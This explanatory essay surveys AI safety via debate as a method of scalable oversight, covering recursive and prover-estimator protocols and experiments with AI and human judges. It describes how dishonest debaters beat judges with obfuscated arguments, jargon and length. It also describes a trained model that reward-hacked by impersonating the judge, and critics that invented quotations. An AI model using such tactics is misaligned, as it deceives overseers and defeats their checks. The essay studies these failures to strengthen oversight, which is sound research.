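An overseer who relies on a reviewer to find flaws is more likely to catch them if the reviewer is as capable as the worker and is rewarded for exposing them. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems to expose flaws in each other's answers. Two systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. To get a false claim accepted, a debater has to make an argument whose flaw the opponent can't show to the judge. F is the effort needed to make that argument.

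The proposal depends on the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. They illustrate the hypothesis with a debate about where to go on vacation. One system suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first says that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge knows nothing about passport services, but each debater has a reason to supply the fact that the other has left out.

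In an early experiment, the judge was a program that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It identified 59.4% of the digits without debate and 88.9% when two debaters chose which pixels to reveal. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't invent any. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin stays hidden. At the hospital, a second AI system could likewise do little to expose invented runs if the first agent had written the only log.

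### One subclaim at a time

Suppose the agent has to defend its report on method seven against an opponent with access to the same files. The agent has rewritten the scoring script, as before. A *recursive debate* might go like this:

1. The agent splits its claim into subclaims: the records are complete, all sixty runs took place, the scoring script is right, and the tables match the scores.
2. The opponent picks the scoring script.
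3. The agent splits that subclaim again: the script reads the right file, compares each prediction with the right appointment, and adds up the results correctly.
4. The opponent picks the comparison and points to a line that accepts any missed appointment in the same month.
5. The analyst reads that line and decides who is right.

The judge decides only the last point in dispute. She can accept the other subclaims as true because the opponent had an incentive to attack the weakest one, though this assumes the opponent could tell which one it was.

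Irving and colleagues give a mathematical example with a much larger saving. There are 50,847,534 primes below a billion. If a debater claims there is one more, it must also give counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, and at least one of those must be wrong. The opponent picks a half with a wrong count, the debater splits that half again, and after 30 rounds one number is left. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime. The sum-check protocol exposes a false total in much the same way.

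Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to work out which questions debate can settle. Their judge has working time that grows only polynomially with the length of the question. If one AI system shows this judge a solution, the judge can settle questions in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. If two systems debate perfectly, the judge can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such question is who wins a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

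The judge also needs to read very little, so C is tiny. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a calculation made up of simple logical steps. One debater writes down the result of every step, and the other points to a step it says is wrong. For a calculation of about a billion steps, the judge needs to read only 33 bits, 30 to identify the disputed step and three for its two inputs and its result.

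Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting example, the opponent has to know which half contains the false count. A laptop can count the primes below a billion, but even the best known methods would take far too long to count those below a 100-digit number. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies for this reason. Real debaters may know that a claim is false without being able to find the false part.

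### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests of debate with human debaters and judges. The questions were mostly about simple but counterintuitive physics, according to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). Dishonest debaters gave evasive or ambiguous answers, so the team changed the rules to stop them. One new rule, *cross-examination*, lets the opponent question a saved copy of a debater about what an earlier statement meant. The copy has no record of the debate after that statement, so it can't adjust the meaning to suit later arguments.

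The team found no fix for another tactic. A dishonest debater could often make an *obfuscated argument*, which has a fatal error that neither side can locate.

Barnes and Christiano describe how a debater could defend a false conclusion. The debater picks a related statement that neither side can settle, then claims that the statement is true and that the conclusion follows from it. One of these claims must be false, because a true statement can't lead to a false conclusion. The opponent knows this but can't tell which claim to attack. With some care, the dishonest debater can keep splitting the two claims into more and more claims, only one of which is false.

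Suppose the debater ends up with 100 subclaims, one of them false, and neither side can tell which. A random challenge has a 1% chance of finding it. Otherwise, the judge examines a true subclaim and the liar wins. The judge would also examine a true subclaim if the argument were honest and all 100 were true, so a judge who starts at even odds and sees the challenged subclaim hold up should be only 50.3% confident that the argument is sound. Checking 95 subclaims would give a 95% chance of finding the false one, but then the debate would save almost no work.

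Here, adding detail makes the forgery harder to detect. A random challenge finds the one false subclaim 10% of the time when there are ten subclaims, but only 0.1% of the time when there are a thousand. All the other subclaims are true, so they agree easily. This undermines the argument from detail, which assumed that a longer fake is harder to make because more parts have to agree. F is roughly the effort of writing the subclaims down, while refuting them may take far more effort than either debater can manage.

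An extreme case involves RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater could claim that it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above. At least one of those claims is false, but an opponent who could always tell which one was false would be able to find the factors. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate, because the judge might learn that finding factors is much harder than testing for primes. They were more worried about their physics arguments, which looked like honest arguments.

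The opponent can object that such an argument looks suspicious because it is long and complicated and fails if one step fails. But honest arguments can be like that too. One honest argument from the physics debates had about 30 parts when less than half of it had been written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on its final points, which Barnes and Christiano considered probably unreasonable. If judges rejected every such argument, a dishonest debater could win by making the same objection to an honest argument.

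An expert may have good reason to distrust an argument because it isn't how a physicist would approach the problem. But that feeling comes from having solved many problems, and the expert may be unable to turn it into steps that a layperson can check.

Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, but they don't report how often judges accepted them. The arguments' advantage to liars was less clear in free-form debates, where liars had plenty of other tactics. Barnes and Christiano concluded that overseers could trust an argument if it was small enough for the debaters to find any flaw by searching, or robust enough to be wrong only if it had many flaws. For example, if at least 30 of an argument's 100 subclaims had to be false for its conclusion to be wrong, then challenging a random subclaim of a wrong argument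 would find a false one at least 30% of the time.

### Writing everything out, or estimating the doubt

Later protocols each rely on one of these two properties. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces debates in which an honest debater can succeed with a polynomial number of steps, even if a dishonest one takes exponentially many. This requires the debaters to write out the complete argument in steps that a human could judge, which lets the opponent search all of it for a flaw.

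This would mean explaining how and why every part of a large piece of software works. It also limits debate to arguments short enough to write out, so it doesn't help an expert who knows the answer but can't spell out the reasons.

*Prover-estimator debate*, first published in 2025, keeps the recursion but no longer asks the opponent to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the current version, which works roughly like this:

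1. The prover splits its claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator says how likely each subclaim is to be true, and how likely each combination is.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. The prover splits that subclaim, and they repeat the process until they reach something a human can judge.

In each round, the estimator's previous probability is compared with its new ones, and in the last round its probability is compared with the human's judgment. If the prover correctly named the direction of an error, it earns a reward proportional to the error's size.

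In the case with 100 subclaims, the estimator can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. That gives each subclaim a 99% chance of being true and the conclusion no chance. The prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, so it will probably pick a true subclaim. The estimator's probability for that subclaim is off by only one percentage point, so the prover earns almost nothing and the estimator wins without finding the flaw.

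The same answer works against an honest argument whose 100 subclaims are all true and all necessary. The estimator can again assign each subclaim a probability of 99% and the conclusion 0%, and the honest prover can expose only errors of one percentage point. The protocol can't distinguish the two arguments, so it rejects both. It guarantees an honest prover success only if the argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

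Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a certain drug effective. Suppose 60 of 90 studies do. At least 15 of those 60 would have to be wrong for the claim to be false. An estimator who insists that it is false therefore has to put the average chance that each of the 60 is wrong at 25% or more, and an honest prover can earn a good reward by showing that one of them holds up.

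| | 60 of 90 studies favor the drug | 100 subclaims that must all be true |
|---|---|---|
| Average doubt per supporting item needed to reject the conclusion with certainty | 25% | 1% |
| Most that 1% doubts about each item can add to the doubt about the conclusion | 4 percentage points | 100 percentage points |

Mathematical proofs often fail this condition, because one bad step can ruin them. So does the claim that a large program has no security holes, if that claim depends on every part being secure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and leave the less precise ones to prover-estimator debate. The protocol rejects unstable arguments, so they don't help a liar, but it will also reject some honest work.

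By the theorem, an honest estimator needs effort comparable to the prover's, but this holds only if each round has few subclaims. The bound on the estimator's computation grows more than eightfold with each extra subclaim in a round. With 100 at once, it would exceed 10^90 operations, so the prover would have to introduce them a few at a time. The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists. Its method for constructing one requires the correct answers, so in practice developers would have to hope that training produces one.

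The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. It could help a developer train an agent to answer honestly, but the hospital's analyst couldn't use it to determine whether this particular report is right. The main theorem needed repair because an earlier version defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers who are now coauthors found and fixed the error.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained a prover and an estimator on reading-comprehension questions. The models didn't learn to reason truthfully, and settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed nothing useful. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models learn in training, and say that scale isn't the only problem. But they used models with only about a billion weights and updated the prover at most 20 times, so the experiment is weak evidence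 about larger systems.

### Experiments up to 2024

Most early experiments used questions about a short story that the debaters could read and quote from but the judge couldn't see. In this setting, debate generally helped more than *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained models to debate copies of themselves, which raised the judge's accuracy by about 4%.

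Consultancy, in which a lone adviser argues to the judge, was sometimes too weak a baseline for debate. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this research, Julian Michael describes an AI judge that agreed with the adviser about 90% of the time. Arnesen and colleagues trained a better-calibrated judge, and debate still outperformed consultancy.

A more serious limitation was that the judge could not see the story. Part of the benefit came from debaters supplying evidence the judge lacked, rather than exposing flaws in something the judge could already see. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not significantly outperform asking the weaker judge model the question directly, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

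### Newer tests with AI judges

Results from 2026 are better, though they depend on the models. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model answer programming and logic problems. A critic then agreed or disagreed with each answer, and a weaker model, which saw the whole problem, judged whether the answer was correct. The table shows how much better the judge did with a critic than with an unopposed adviser. The score, from 0 to 100, averages how well the judge recognized correct answers and how well it recognized incorrect ones.

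| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Neither was true of the other two pairs. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but an overseer could test for both conditions before relying on debate. A single critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds made no measurable difference.

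A model that trains against a judge for a long time may learn to fool it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, rewarding it when a weaker model judged its answer correct. Without a critic, the model learned to insert commentary that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its answers did this by 30% of the way through training. The judge became less reliable, and accuracy fell after an early peak.

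When the model also trained as a critic of its own solutions, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. The accuracy also lasted, which matters more than the small two-point gain when there is no answer key, because a developer then can't see when to stop training.

The critic can cheat too. In early tests without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, although a subtle error might take more to explain. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and the judge often accepted them. Letting the first debater reply improved the judge's decisions. Even if a lie is easy to refute, the refutation only helps if the judge can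 recognize it.

It is unclear how much the critic needs a reward for winning. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, had models write multiple answers and critiques, then selected those that did best with the judge. On 28 questions, adding a critic generally improved accuracy, but selecting stronger critiques brought no measurable further improvement. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary tests that a critic didn't help if it stayed fixed during training. Both findings could be right, because a model that trains for long enough may learn to get past a fixed critic, whereas Arcadia Alignment only picked the best of a few attempts.

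### Human judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments for human judges. The team arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a conversation with a single adviser left it about the same (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Debate clearly corrected some false beliefs, but the judges had only two answers to choose from, so random guessing would have been right half the time.

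Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance.

People can also be persuaded by things unrelated to the evidence. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, showed 369 participants debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In some versions, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or repeated appeals to facts introduced early on. These tricks moved judgments toward that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit.

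That figure probably overstates the effect of typical rhetoric, because the team kept only debates in which the tricks had changed at least one AI judge's verdict. No single trick had a statistically significant effect. Still, such tricks take a language model almost no effort, so they lower F for a false argument even when its flaw is easy to find.

None of these tests of AI and human judges was designed to measure obfuscated arguments. They mostly show how judges respond in the easier case, where a critic can find something specific to say.

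### What else debate would need

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a model trained through debate is safe. The debate rules have to make honesty the best strategy for both debaters and make an obfuscated argument lose. Under the older rules, such an argument can force a draw because neither side can find the flaw.

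Even with good rules, training has to lead the models to that honest strategy, which requires them to explore widely enough to find it. For instance, two copies of a model that never expose each other's lies may never learn that doing so would earn a reward.

The human judgments at the end of each debate must also be sound. Random mistakes may average out over many debates, but debaters learn to exploit a consistent bias, such as a preference for jargon. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this problem as unsolved, along with the possibility that debaters could hide information in their subclaims.
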